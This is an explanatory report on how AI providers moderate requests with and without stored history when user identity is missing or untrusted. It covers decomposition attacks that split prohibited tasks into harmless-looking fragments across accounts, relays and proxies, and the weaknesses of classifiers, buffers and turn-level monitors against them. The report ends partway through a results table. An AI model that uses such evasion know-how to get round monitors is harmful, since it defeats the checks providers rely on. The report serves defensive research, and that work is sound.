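# Moderating language model requests with and without history when user identity is missing or untrusted

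## What moderation with and without history means

Companies that offer large language models as a service set rules on what the models may help with and check requests against those rules. This checking is usually called moderation, and the software that does it is called a monitor. For each request, the monitor returns a decision to allow or block it, often before the user sees any of the answer.

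Stateless moderation uses only the current request and the context sent with it, while stateful moderation also uses earlier requests that the service has stored. The choice matters because a person can split a prohibited task into requests that each look permissible and combine the answers afterwards, which researchers call decomposition. Detecting it requires looking at several of those requests together. Providers normally find related requests by checking who sent them, but they often don't know, because people pool and resell accounts, and an application between the user and the provider may not pass on the user's identity.

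### What arrives in one call

Software such as chat applications, coding assistants and customer-service tools reaches a model through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program requests a service from another. The fields listed in Anthropic's *Create a Message* are a fair guide to what one call contains. Each call includes the messages and a secret key, which the provider uses to identify the customer to bill. It may also include a system prompt, in which the application's developer sets the model's role, and definitions of tools the model may use. Other optional fields are an opaque user ID, which Anthropic may use to help detect abuse, and the ID of a user profile, for customers who act on someone else's behalf.

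A model's numerical parameters stay fixed when it answers a request, so its next answer depends only on the text in the next call. A chatbot appears to remember because the client, the program on the user's side, resends the whole transcript at every turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface as stateless by default and tells developers to send the full conversation each time. The fifth turn of a chat therefore arrives as one request with nine messages, five from the user and four from the model.

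A monitor that reads only the current request can therefore still read a whole conversation. But that transcript is not a reliable record, because the client composes it, and Anthropic tells developers that they may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. A provider that wants to know what its model actually answered has to keep its own copy.

Some providers store conversation history as a convenience to developers. OpenAI calls each text generation request "independent and stateless", but lets developers point to a previous response by its ID or open a stored conversation with its own ID. It saves responses for 30 days by default, and developers can turn this off. The model still processes the earlier text again at every turn, and OpenAI bills for it. Storing this history doesn't make moderation stateful unless the monitor consults it when judging a request.

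### Conversation, session, account, person

"The user's history" can mean four different things, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

A conversation is a series of turns that the model reads together. A session is a period of use, such as one login or one run of a coding assistant. A user can open several conversations in one session, and a conversation can continue after that session ends. For example, OpenAI lets developers continue a stored conversation across sessions and devices. An account is the customer's ongoing arrangement with the provider, including its keys and payment method, while a person is whoever wants the answer.

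The step from account to person is the least reliable. Anthropic designed its user profiles for customers that serve many end users or resell access to other companies, so a single account can represent thousands of people the provider has never dealt with. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a safety identifier to each request. This is a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address that stays the same over time. For visitors who have not logged in, developers may use a session ID instead, which does not link a person's requests across sessions. One person can also hold several accounts.

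A monitor described as working "per user" works per key, identifier or login. A more careful term is "linkable group", meaning the requests that the service can connect to one another through account, payment, timing or network data. A linkable group may contain all of one person's requests, some of them, or those of a whole company.

### The two decisions in symbols

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, a proposal for a monitor that uses no identity data, give a notation that serves for both kinds of moderation. All requests reaching the service form a stream in order of arrival,

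$$q_1, q_2, \ldots, q_t, \ldots$$

where $q_t$ is the request at step $t$, taken here to include any earlier turns that the client resent. The history before step $t$ is

$$H_{t-1} = \{q_1, \ldots, q_{t-1}\}.$$

A stateless monitor computes $F(q_t)$, and a stateful monitor computes $F(q_t, H_{t-1})$. Either way the result is 1 for allow or 0 for block.

The history in this definition is global, so it holds everyone's requests. Sun and colleagues chose it because they assume, as a worst case for research, that the monitor receives text without trustworthy information about who sent it. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower history, in which the monitor reasons over a buffer of past queries and responses under one stable account identifier. This amounts to keeping only the entries of $H_{t-1}$ that share an account with $q_t$.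 Both designs are stateful, but the narrow one depends on the identifier being right, while the global one requires finding a few related requests among everyone else's.

Decomposition splits a prohibited task $I$ into fragments $x_1, \ldots, x_n$ whose answers together suffice for $I$. The stateless monitor blocks $I$ when somebody asks for it outright, so $F(I) = 0$, but it allows every fragment, so $F(x_i) = 1$ for each $i$. The fragments may arrive in any order, with any number of other people's requests in between.

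### One essay in four requests

Suppose a tutoring service prohibits exactly one thing, which is writing a student's graded essay. It may explain, summarise and answer questions. A student who owes an essay on the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940 sends these requests:

1. What did engineers of the 1930s assume about wind and suspension bridges?
2. Describe in one paragraph how the bridge's deck moved on the morning it fell.
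3. Explain aeroelastic flutter in 150 words.
4. How did bridge designers change their methods afterwards?

Any tutor would answer all four requests, and the answers joined in order make up the essay. Each request is a fragment, and the four together are a campaign. Answer pooling is the step where the student pastes the answers together on their own computer.

If the student asks everything in one conversation, the fourth call includes the first three questions and their answers. A stateless monitor then receives the whole essay, which is enough evidence to draw the conclusion, though it may still fail to do so.

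If the student instead opens a new conversation for each question, the fourth call contains only one sentence about bridge design. In the stream, hundreds of other people's requests, for things like soup recipes and spreadsheet formulas, separate the question about flutter from the question about the deck. Sorting the stream by account brings the four questions back together if the student used a single account. If the whole school shares a login, sorting leaves them mixed with the homework of several hundred classmates. If each request came through a different account, the four questions stay separate even after sorting.

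A second student might send request 3 word for word while revising for a physics exam. This is a matched control, meaning a harmless user's request for the same piece of help requested in a fragment. The two calls are identical, so $F(q_t)$ has the same value for both. A stateless monitor must therefore allow both or block both, even with a better classifier or a stricter threshold.

In the essay example, the student's four questions share an obvious subject. Sun and colleagues stress that the fragments of a real task may have almost nothing in common on the surface, which makes the monitor's job harder. Unlike the student's questions, though, some real fragments are refused. Brown and colleagues split difficult biosecurity questions into fragments and found that one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 42% of the fragments, compared with 3% of the original questions when asked directly. Because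 the model refused more than half of the fragments, checking single requests is still somewhat useful.

### How monitors read text, and how to score them

Nearly every design uses an encoder, a smaller model that turns a text into an embedding in one pass and generates no text. An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that places similar texts close together. The questions about flutter and the bridge deck would be near each other, and the soup recipe far away. Comparing two embeddings takes very little computing, so a service can store millions and search them for neighbours of each new request. However, the distance between embeddings measures similarity of content, and people with different purposes can ask for the same content. For example, the distance between the physics student's question and the essay writer's is zero, although their purposes differ.

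A generative classifier is a language model that judges a request by writing a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. Given the four bridge questions together, it could work out that they add up to an essay. Writing the output piece by piece takes time, and if the user's answer has to wait for the verdict, this increases the time to first token (the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer).

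Two numbers describe how well a monitor performs. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks, and campaign recall is the share of campaigns in which it blocks at least one request. Even with a low false positive rate, most blocks can be mistakes. In a service with a million requests a day, 40 of which are fragments belonging to ten campaigns, a false positive rate of 0.1% means about 1,000 blocked requests from harmless users every day. Even if the monitor also blocked all 40 fragments, about 96% of its blocks would affect harmless users. Campaign recall doesn't measure how early the monitor intervenes. If it stops the student only at request 4, the campaign counts as caught even though the student already has three quarters of an essay.

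### Evidence that people split tasks

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) gives an early and clear statement of the problem. It credits Glukhov and colleagues (2023) with the earlier argument that refusals cannot guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks are combinations of harmless ones that a single model will perform. The paper extends this argument to two models, observing that many prohibited tasks combine a hard, harmless part with an easy, harmful one. A capable model with strict rules will do the hard part, and a weak model with loose rules can do the easy part.

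The experiment used 300 programming tasks, each of which called for working code with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, the more capable model, never succeeded alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker model whose weights anyone can download, succeeded 2% of the time, or about 3% when it did the task in stages. When Opus wrote secure code and Llama then altered it, the pair succeeded in 43% of cases. The tasks were synthetic and another language model, GPT-4, marked the results, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution, but the large increase from 3% to 43% is probably real. A monitor run by Opus's provider would have seen only requests for ordinary, secure code, because the request that revealed the harmful purpose went to Llama.

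Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The operators targeted roughly 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. The operators' framework, built around Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, split attacks into small technical tasks, each of which "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The framework kept track of the attack and automatically pooled results across many sessions. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators also deceived the model by claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

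Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack triggered detection". Only a series of requests can show that an attack is sustained, so the case supports keeping some history. At their peak, the operators sent thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than anyone could type. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation and banned accounts as it identified them. It has not published which signals first triggered detection or how it linked the accounts, so the case does not favor any one method of linking requests. The campaign was also unusually easy to notice because of its volume, and a slower one, with four requests in a month, would not have stood out in the same way.

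The second body of field evidence comes from the attackers' side. In August 2026 Cisco Talos, Cisco's threat-intelligence group, published an analysis of prompt logs from machines on which criminals and others had run AI coding tools. Talos found that people split risky work across sessions and files, and that this worked. Its clearest example is a toolkit named Hephaestus, which divided an intrusion among more than a dozen specialised agents, none of which had the full objective. Talos attributes the toolkit's success to guardrails that judge each request on its own, and saw little or no sign of models objecting.

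According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers exposed these logs online by accident, so the sample is biased towards careless people. Logs from a user's machine also record the model's answers but not what the provider's staff noticed later. Talos doesn't report how often each technique occurred.

It does report that one of the most common techniques was simpler than splitting: users claimed to own the systems, and the model accepted the claim. A history of earlier requests adds little there, since the doubtful claim and the request it excuses are in the same conversation. In another case, a model began to object to a man building tools to flood websites with traffic, but only after it had written the basic version for him. One actor, after meeting refusals, moved to a model without restrictions and finished the job there, so even a complete record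 of the first model's traffic would have covered only the opening part of that campaign.

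## Which identity signals a provider still has

A provider can decide which earlier requests belong with the current one only from signals such as an account, a payment or a network address. Each signal links a different set of requests.

| Signal | What it links | Who can falsify it | When it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | Requests under one contract with the provider | Anyone who registers under a false name or buys a login | On free services that need no login |
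| API key | Requests from one piece of software or one team | Anyone who steals or shares the key | On chat websites, where a login takes its place |
| End-user identifier | One person's requests within one application | The application's developer, who chooses the value | When the developer leaves the field empty |
| Payment method | Accounts that pay with the same card | Holders of stolen or temporary cards | On free credit, or when a reseller pays |
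| Device | Sessions in one browser or on one computer | Anyone with software that imitates another device | When an application's server makes the call |
| Network address | Requests from one connection | Anyone who routes traffic through other networks | Behind an application or relay, which has its own address |
| Timing | Accounts that are active in step | Anyone who can delay requests, including an intermediary | Never, but a handful of requests shows no pattern |
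| Writing style and topic | Texts that resemble each other | The writer, or software that rewrites the text | In very short requests |

The account, API key and end-user identifier are labels that somebody declares. The provider records network addresses and arrival times itself, so a customer can't just enter different values. But an intermediary replaces the user's address with its own and can also change the timing.

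These signals fail in two ways, which a monitor should treat differently. Identity is missing when someone along the way doesn't pass it on, often for innocent reasons, and untrusted when someone supplies a false identifier. A monitor can detect an empty field, but a false identifier looks exactly like a real one.

### Missing identity

The simplest gap is an application that knows its users but leaves the optional identifier field empty. In *LLM Code Smells*, Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026) call this an anonymous inference call and search for it in the Python code of 692 open-source projects. Their tool flags code that calls a model without sending an identifier, even though a user's ID or session is available. It found eight such calls in five projects (0.72% of projects), and the researchers confirmed by hand that the alerts were correct.

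The other 99% don't necessarily identify their users. The tool reads one file at a time, so it misses an application that handles logins in one file and calls the model from another. It also ignores code with no visible sign of multiple users. The researchers say the low figure may reflect what the tool can't observe, and they had too few examples to estimate how many cases it misses. The study doesn't show what share of live traffic arrives without an identifier.

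Identity can also disappear at a gateway or relay, a service that gives developers one interface to models from several providers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains how to prevent this. The developer has to set an identifier for each end user, which lets providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic act against one person without affecting the rest of the team's traffic.

Many relays send different customers' requests through the same provider keys by default. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source gateway programs and found that none tied a customer to a particular provider key unless the operator configured it. The programs chose keys by model, group or route, and three of the five chose again for every request. When one relay buys access from another, the inner relay can also overwrite the customer identity that the outer one passed on. The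 researchers were studying leaks through providers' caches of recent prompts, so they did not measure how often relays drop safety identifiers.

OpenRouter, one of the largest relays, reports 10 million users. Anthropic lets an organisation divide its traffic into at most 100 workspaces, so even a conscientious relay with more than 100 customers can't give each one a separate workspace.

Anonymising proxies remove identity on purpose. A user buys credit from the proxy, which forwards the text without the user's network address or other identifying data. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) describes these services as a defence against providers that could otherwise build detailed profiles from sensitive conversations. Many proxy customers presumably send nothing a moderator would object to.

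### Untrusted identity

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes hacking groups that use ready-made software to obtain and manage accounts in bulk. One group, which Google links to China, used public tools to pool several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind a single interface. Another tried a script that automatically registers premium accounts and immediately cancels them. Some tools also disguise the browser and hardware, which weakens the device signal.

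Google recommends that providers analyse network data associated with services that pool accounts. This can be useful even when it doesn't identify a single user. If an account is known to belong to a pool, a monitor can avoid treating its history as one person's.

Payment identifies users less reliably than it seems to. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard, who found that sellers of very cheap access rely on free credit for new accounts, stolen cards and reversed payments. Some also route their customers' requests through other companies' poorly secured support chatbots. The provider then sees a genuine business with a genuine card and an unusually busy chatbot. A stolen key also makes the thief look like a genuine customer, because the thief's requests join the owner's history. According to SecurityBrief US, a later Google report found that average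 underground prices for AI accounts had more than doubled in 2026, and that some thieves now target the configuration files where coding assistants may store keys.

Most people who buy from an unofficial reseller are probably not planning anything prohibited, though. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow APIs", which sell access to well-known models through undocumented routes, often in countries where the provider does not operate. It identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, 116 of them accepted at peer-reviewed venues. Individuals who did not clearly disclose their identity ran 15 of the 17. A provider that treated every request from such a service as suspect would block many researchers who wanted a lower price or had no official access.

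The reseller may not forward the request to the advertised model. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) at three services, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise the model from its answers. A fragment sent through such a service might therefore never reach the provider whose model the customer thinks they are using. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) covers 20 relays that offer the newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, ten of them below the official price.

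### Splitting and merging

Bad identity data produces two errors. Splitting means that the service treats one person's requests as if they came from several people, and merging means that it treats several people's requests as if they came from one. Pham and colleagues use a pair of measures that capture both. For a request $i$, let $C_i$ be the linkable group in which the service places it, and $A_i$ all the requests that its author really sent. Then

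$$\text{precision}(i) = \frac{|C_i \cap A_i|}{|C_i|}, \qquad \text{recall}(i) = \frac{|C_i \cap A_i|}{|A_i|}.$$

Precision falls when the service merges different people's requests, and recall falls when it splits one person's requests. Recall here covers one author's requests, unlike campaign recall. Suppose 100 students each send four requests to the tutoring service, and one of them is the student with the essay on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. The figures for that student's requests are as follows.

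| How the requests arrive | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each student has one account | 100% | 100% |
| The essay writer uses four accounts | 100% | 25% |
| The whole school shares one login | 1% | 100% |
| A relay spreads every student's requests evenly over four keys | 1% | 25% |

The relay is the worst case because only one of the 100 requests on each key comes from the essay writer. It is also realistic, since three of the five gateway programs choose a key separately for each request.

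Splitting one user's requests across several identities mostly helps people with a prohibited purpose. Merging several users' requests under one identity can also hide a campaign, but it harms uninvolved users too. A monitor might combine one student's question about flutter with another's about the bridge deck and wrongly infer that both are for the same essay.

The harm is greater when the provider acts against a whole group. If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above a threshold and the customer sends no identifiers for its end users, it may temporarily cut off the entire organisation's access to the models concerned. If the customer does send identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user involved, after human review and warnings.

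A block on one identifier has the opposite weakness, because the same person could return under a new one. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company can respond to high-confidence violations by blocking an identifier from all future GPT-5 requests, and it cannot currently reverse the block. OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts but has no direct way to check whether developers do this. If the identifier belonged to a shared login, everyone else who used it stays locked out.

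### The accounts behind 16 million exchanges

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both errors on a large scale. The company accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of distilling its Claude models, or training their own models on Claude's answers. It attributes more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In all, it counts over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of roughly 670 per account, which a busy developer could produce. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations, and Anthropic's post does not include the underlying records.

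Anthropic does not sell commercial access in China, and it says the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. One of these networks ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. An account's history in such a network would be incomplete and full of other people's requests.

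Other signals remained. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods, had identical traffic patterns and were active at coordinated times. Anthropic says that request metadata (data attached to a request other than its text) led it to particular researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it combined metadata with infrastructure evidence and compared the timing with the company's published product plans. It also used network addresses and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. Anthropic does not say in the post which metadata fields were useful, perhaps because that would help the next group remove them.

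The case is good evidence that investigators can link accounts whose declared identities are false, sometimes while an operation is still running. Anthropic found the MiniMax operation at that stage and watched it move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours. But Anthropic reports no false positive rate, and nobody can count the operations it missed.

Distillation is also much easier to recognise than a single task split into separate requests. Anthropic's example is a bland prompt to act as an expert data analyst, which is unremarkable until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Someone who splits a task into four questions on different subjects produces no such repetition, and if each question comes through a different reseller, the provider may find no shared payment or timing either.

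### Linking requests by their text

An effective anonymising proxy leaves the provider with only the text. Pham and colleagues measured how well text works as an identity signal with PromptAnonBench, a benchmark they built from the users' side of real conversations in two public datasets.

WildChat supplied 172,509 conversations between 25,357 users and OpenAI models. Its records contain no names, so the researchers defined a user as a combination of scrambled network address, language setting and browser description, which is only a linkable group. SWE-Chat supplied 3,989 conversations between 146 software developers and coding assistants, mostly Claude Code. The researchers identified these developers by GitHub username or, if that was missing, by the name of the code repository. They removed these names, file paths and web addresses from the text. The conversations are short, with a median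 of 45 words in WildChat and 58 in SWE-Chat.

The researchers sorted each dataset by date, treated the last quarter as anonymous, and tried to match those conversations to users from the earlier three quarters. Their simplest method turns every conversation into an embedding, finds the known conversation nearest to each anonymous one, and attributes both to the same user. If the match is too weak, the method labels the user unknown, which matters because some people in the anonymous set had never appeared before.

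The identification rate is the share of known users for whom the method correctly matched at least one conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of unknown users for whom it wrongly matched at least one conversation to someone else. At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the embedding methods identified about 50 to 75% of known SWE-Chat users and up to about 10% of known WildChat users. Random guessing identified at most 5% and 1%, respectively.

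The SWE-Chat result rests on only about 30 known users, compared with 500 to 1,500 for WildChat. Developers often return to the same project, and an embedding captures subject matter as well as style, so part of the success may come from recognising the project rather than the writer. Matching was less accurate when the known conversations were older, and the embedding methods generally did better on longer conversations. The researchers also tried grouping anonymous conversations by author without any known users. These groupings scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on SWE-Chat and 0.4 to 0.5 on WildChat, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Simple baselines scored 0.1 to 0.3.

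These links are too weak for blocking. Suppose 100,000 people use a proxy and the provider has banned 100 of them. At the WildChat rates, matching would find about 10 of the 100 and wrongly match about 9,990 of the others, so only one match in a thousand would be right. Even if it found 75 of the 100, as in the best SWE-Chat result, more than 99% of the matches would be wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce the false matches but also lose true ones.

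The score also sets a lower bar than monitoring requires. One correct match is enough to count a user as identified, but a monitor needs several fragments of the same campaign, and the text alone does not always show that they are linked.

One correct match can be enough to harm privacy, since it links a known account to a conversation that its author believed was anonymous. Pham and colleagues tested tools that rewrite prompts in a uniform style or remove names and catchphrases, but these barely changed the identification rate. A provider that linked proxy traffic by text would mostly expose regular customers with long conversations about one project, while a person who asked four short questions would be much harder to find. Privacy-preserving credentials are one attempt to recognise returning users without exposing them in this way.

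## Judging one request or one account at a time

A provider that can't tell which requests belong together can still judge each one separately. This stateless check stops a lot of misuse, because a single request that asks for something prohibited, or an answer that would supply it, is enough evidence.

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 491 synthetic programming tasks that had an unauthorised purpose. Two commercial models refused all 491 when asked outright. A local model that does not refuse requests then split each task into two to six requests, and the researchers sent each request once, by itself, to the service they were testing. For 262 tasks, every returned piece of code passed its tests and the pieces worked together. The other 229 failed because some of the code did not work or did not fit together.

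A better classifier can't close this gap, because a fragment and its matched control can be identical. Take one particular piece of help, and let $f$ be the number of fragments that ask for it and $c$ the number of matched controls. If the wording gives no further clue, the chance that any one of these requests is a fragment is

$$\frac{f}{f + c}.$$

Given a single request, even a perfect classifier could only output the fraction of such requests that come from people misusing the service. If one essay writer and 999 physics students ask the tutoring service about flutter, that fraction is 0.1%, and the service would have to turn away 999 students to stop one essay. Wording sometimes gives a clue, so a single-request check can catch careless people, but someone who splits up a task can choose wording that gives no clue.

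### Refusing the whole topic

A provider could reply that it doesn't need to tell the two groups apart, because it can refuse everyone who asks about a dangerous subject. It wouldn't have to refuse every fragment of a task, since withholding one essential piece would leave the task incomplete.

Sun and colleagues calculated the minimum number of harmless requests this policy would refuse. For 91 of their tasks, they collected 11,393 matched controls, which asked for the same pieces of code in harmless settings. They then assumed a monitor that identifies exactly which piece each request would supply and, for each task, refuses only requests for the essential piece that harmless users request least. Disrupting a quarter of the tasks meant refusing 2.2% of the matched controls, and disrupting all of them meant refusing 17.5%.

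The refusals could be a much smaller share of all traffic. If one request in a thousand were a matched control, a refusal rate of 17.5% would affect about 175 requests in a million. But those refusals would all fall on people who work in the field, some of whom would lose a tool they need every day. The estimate is also too low for a real provider, which has no complete list of prohibited tasks and can't map requests to pieces exactly, so it would have to refuse much more broadly. The researchers also generated the matched controls themselves, so the numbers don't measure how often real users ask for each piece.

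Fragments can also look so ordinary that catching them would require forbidding a very wide topic. Brown and colleagues compared the patterns that different prompts produce inside a language model. The patterns for fragments of refused biology questions were mostly close to those for questions that models answer freely, and the more pieces a question was split into, the more harmless the pieces looked.

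Refusing a topic is therefore easiest to defend when the topic is narrow, the possible harm is extreme and few people have an ordinary reason to ask. Providers have not refused questions about biology as a whole. Brown and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons and cyberattacks. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be stricter.

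### How well a classifier ranks fragments

Instead of allowing everything or refusing whole topics, a provider can train a classifier to pick up any clues in a request's wording. Brown and colleagues measured how well this works using *Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses*, a procedure for generating test questions.

They started from WMDP questions and had GPT-4.1 rewrite them to be more dangerous. From 4,800 candidates, they kept the questions that Claude Sonnet refused, that weaker models usually got wrong, and that several capable models answered the same way. This left only 50 biology questions, plus some on cybersecurity. The filters matter because nobody has a reason to split a question that a weak model can already answer. On the 50 biology questions, splitting raised the share answered correctly with GPT-5's help from 1% to between 45% and 51%, depending on the method.

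For the detection test, the researchers split the new questions and the original WMDP questions into fragments. They labelled fragments unsafe if they came from refused questions and safe if they came from WMDP questions, which models answer anyway. They did the same with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model drop its refusals. The labels are therefore based on which question a prompt came from, not on a real person's purpose.

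The researchers reported the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of unsafe prompts a classifier catches against its false positive rate. It has a simpler meaning too. Pick one unsafe prompt $U$ and one safe prompt $S$ at random, and let $s$ be the classifier's suspicion score. Then

$$\text{AUC} = P\big(s(U) > s(S)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}P\big(s(U) = s(S)\big).$$

A classifier that guesses at random scores 0.5, and one that always ranks the unsafe prompt above the safe one scores 1. The classifier here was Llama-Guard-3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model that Meta trained to label text as safe or unsafe.

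| Llama-Guard-3-8B | AUC on fragments | AUC on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| After fine-tuning on similar prompts | 0.76 | 0.89 |

Jailbreaks are easier to detect because the prompt still contains the prohibited request. The fine-tuned classifier was also tested under favourable conditions, since it had trained on a fifth of the same collection of prompts and one model had written all the attacks.

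AUC alone doesn't determine how many unsafe prompts a classifier would catch at a false positive rate that a provider could accept. A rough estimate is possible if we assume that the scores of safe and unsafe prompts follow two bell curves of equal width. At a threshold that blocks 1% of safe prompts, an AUC of 0.60 corresponds to catching about 2% of fragments, and an AUC of 0.76 to about 9%. For jailbreaks, an AUC of 0.89 corresponds to about 28%.

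Moderation that catches 9% of fragments has about a two-thirds chance of blocking at least one in a campaign of twelve, if it catches each independently. However, a harmless user who sends twelve requests has an 11% chance of at least one block. One block may not end a campaign, since the person can ask for the same help in other words.

The safe fragments in this test were not matched controls either, because they came from different, milder questions. The classifier could therefore learn differences in content. If the safe and unsafe groups had contained the same requests, the AUC would have been 0.5 no matter how much the classifier was trained.

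### Windows and buffers for one account

If an account reliably corresponds to one person, the provider can look for suspicious patterns across all of the account's requests. Brown and colleagues tested two ways to do this.

The simpler method is a rolling window, in which the monitor gives a classifier the last $k$ requests from an account together. The researchers kept $k$ below 100 because the requests have to fit into what the classifier can read at once. The method worked well when about half of an account's requests were harmful, but precision (the share of flagged accounts that were harmful) fell as the harmful share fell.

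A suspicion buffer chooses which requests to keep by their content instead of their age:

1. The fine-tuned Llama Guard gives each new request a suspicion score.
2. The monitor keeps the account's 30 highest-scoring requests, however old they are.
3. A second model reads these requests, from most to least suspicious, and labels the account harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the service denies the account's later requests.

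The researchers tested the buffer on simulated users with between 10 and 400 past requests. With the fine-tuned Llama Guard as the second model, AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. With Llama-3-70B, a general model about nine times larger, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The 0.76 is also Llama Guard's score on single fragments, so the comparison is between ranking requests and ranking users, which are slightly different tasks. Still, the larger model's bigger gain suggests that collecting suspicious requests isn't enough unless the second model can work out how they fit together.

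Harmless requests in an account's history also reduced the buffer's precision, though less than the window's. One likely cause is that the buffer still depends on the single-request score. Under the bell-curve assumption, and with an AUC of 0.76, only about a third of the fragments in a history of 400 requests would score high enough for one of the buffer's 30 places, and the rest would not be passed to the second model.

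Merging several users into one account makes this worse. If 100 students share the tutoring service's login and send 40 requests each, the buffer has 30 places for 4,000 requests, and by the same calculation a fragment has about an 8% chance of a place. The rolling window would hold roughly one request per student.

If the essay writer splits the four questions across four accounts, each window or buffer contains only one of them, and the stateful monitor has no more information than a stateless one. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) addresses this by comparing groups of users instead of single accounts.

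### Rereading the requests so far

A window or buffer has to discard some requests, but for shorter series a monitor can keep them all and reread them whenever a new one arrives. Yueh-Han and colleagues (2025) proposed this design and called it a sequential monitor. At each step, a language model reads only the user's side and judges whether the requests so far add up to a harmful goal.

The same researchers built a dataset for this problem, DecomposedHarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes it as a set of harmful tasks for AI agents (models that use tools such as email or a web browser), split into harmless-looking steps that people have checked. The part reused in that paper contains 582 harmful series of requests and 583 harmless ones. Each harmful series has three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the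 request at which the goal becomes achievable.

DecomposedHarm gives a monitor credit for any alarm at or before the labelled request. This is generous, because a monitor that flags the first request in every series gets full credit on the harmful ones, even though nobody has done anything wrong at that point. Only its false alarms on the harmless series would show that it flags indiscriminately.

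Pramod and colleagues apply a stricter rule: the first alarm must come after the agent has committed to something harmful and no later than the action that achieves the goal. In one of their transcripts, this window runs from message 25 to message 68. They tested 17 monitor configurations on simulated transcripts, in which one language model played both the agent and its tools. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on decomposed tasks, but every monitor was poor at identifying when the harm occurred. A provider could therefore use such a monitor to find harmful sessions in its records, but might still fail to interrupt a live session at the right point.

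Some evidence from inside the models also suggests that monitors should read whole conversations. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) reports that a model's internal signs of harmfulness shift during a conversation and often don't match those found in single prompts. A detector trained on single prompts may therefore detect the wrong pattern. The paper also reports that the signs become easier to separate as the conversation continues.

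When a campaign is split across conversations or accounts, the sequential monitor starts a new list of requests for each one, and a list may never contain two related fragments. The monitor also has to find related requests among unrelated ones when several people share an account. Yueh-Han and colleagues tested a similar case by inserting random harmless steps into harmful series, and recognition got worse. Mixing several people's requests in one list can also cause false alarms.

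### Finding the answer that completes a task

The sequential monitor ignores the model's answers. The same questions can be harmless if the model answers in general terms but harmful if it gives precise instructions. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces TurnGate, a monitor that checks each answer before the user sees it.

At turn $t$, TurnGate receives the earlier exchanges, the new request and the model's draft answer, which together form $x_t$. It then passes the draft on or replaces it with a refusal. For a harmful goal $g$, let $\text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1$ if all this information would be enough for a capable person to achieve $g$. The right moment to block is the first turn at which that happens,

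$$t^* = \min\{t : \text{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

and $t^* = \infty$ if it never does. If the student asks all four bridge questions in one conversation, $t^* = 4$. An ideal TurnGate would answer the first three questions and withhold the fourth answer.

To train it, Shen and colleagues had an automated attacker pursue harmful goals in chemistry and cybersecurity through series of innocent-looking questions. An automated evaluator marked the turn, $t^*$, at which the answers became sufficient for the harmful goal. They paired these 8,000 dialogues with 8,000 harmless ones that use the same technical vocabulary. They then trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, first on examples labelled turn by turn and then with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for blocking at $t^*$ and penalised it for blocking too early, missing $t^*$ or interrupting a harmless dialogue.

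The results below come from dialogues about goals absent from TurnGate's training data. A harmful dialogue counts as missed if the monitor blocks after $t^*$ or never blocks. In Intention Analysis, another existing method, a language model first infers what the user wants.

| Monitor | Harmless dialogues allowed | Harmful dialogues missed | Blocked too early | Blocked at $t^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
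| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 99.8% | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2, reading dialogue and draft answer | 82.6% | 78.7% | 7.3% | 13.9% |
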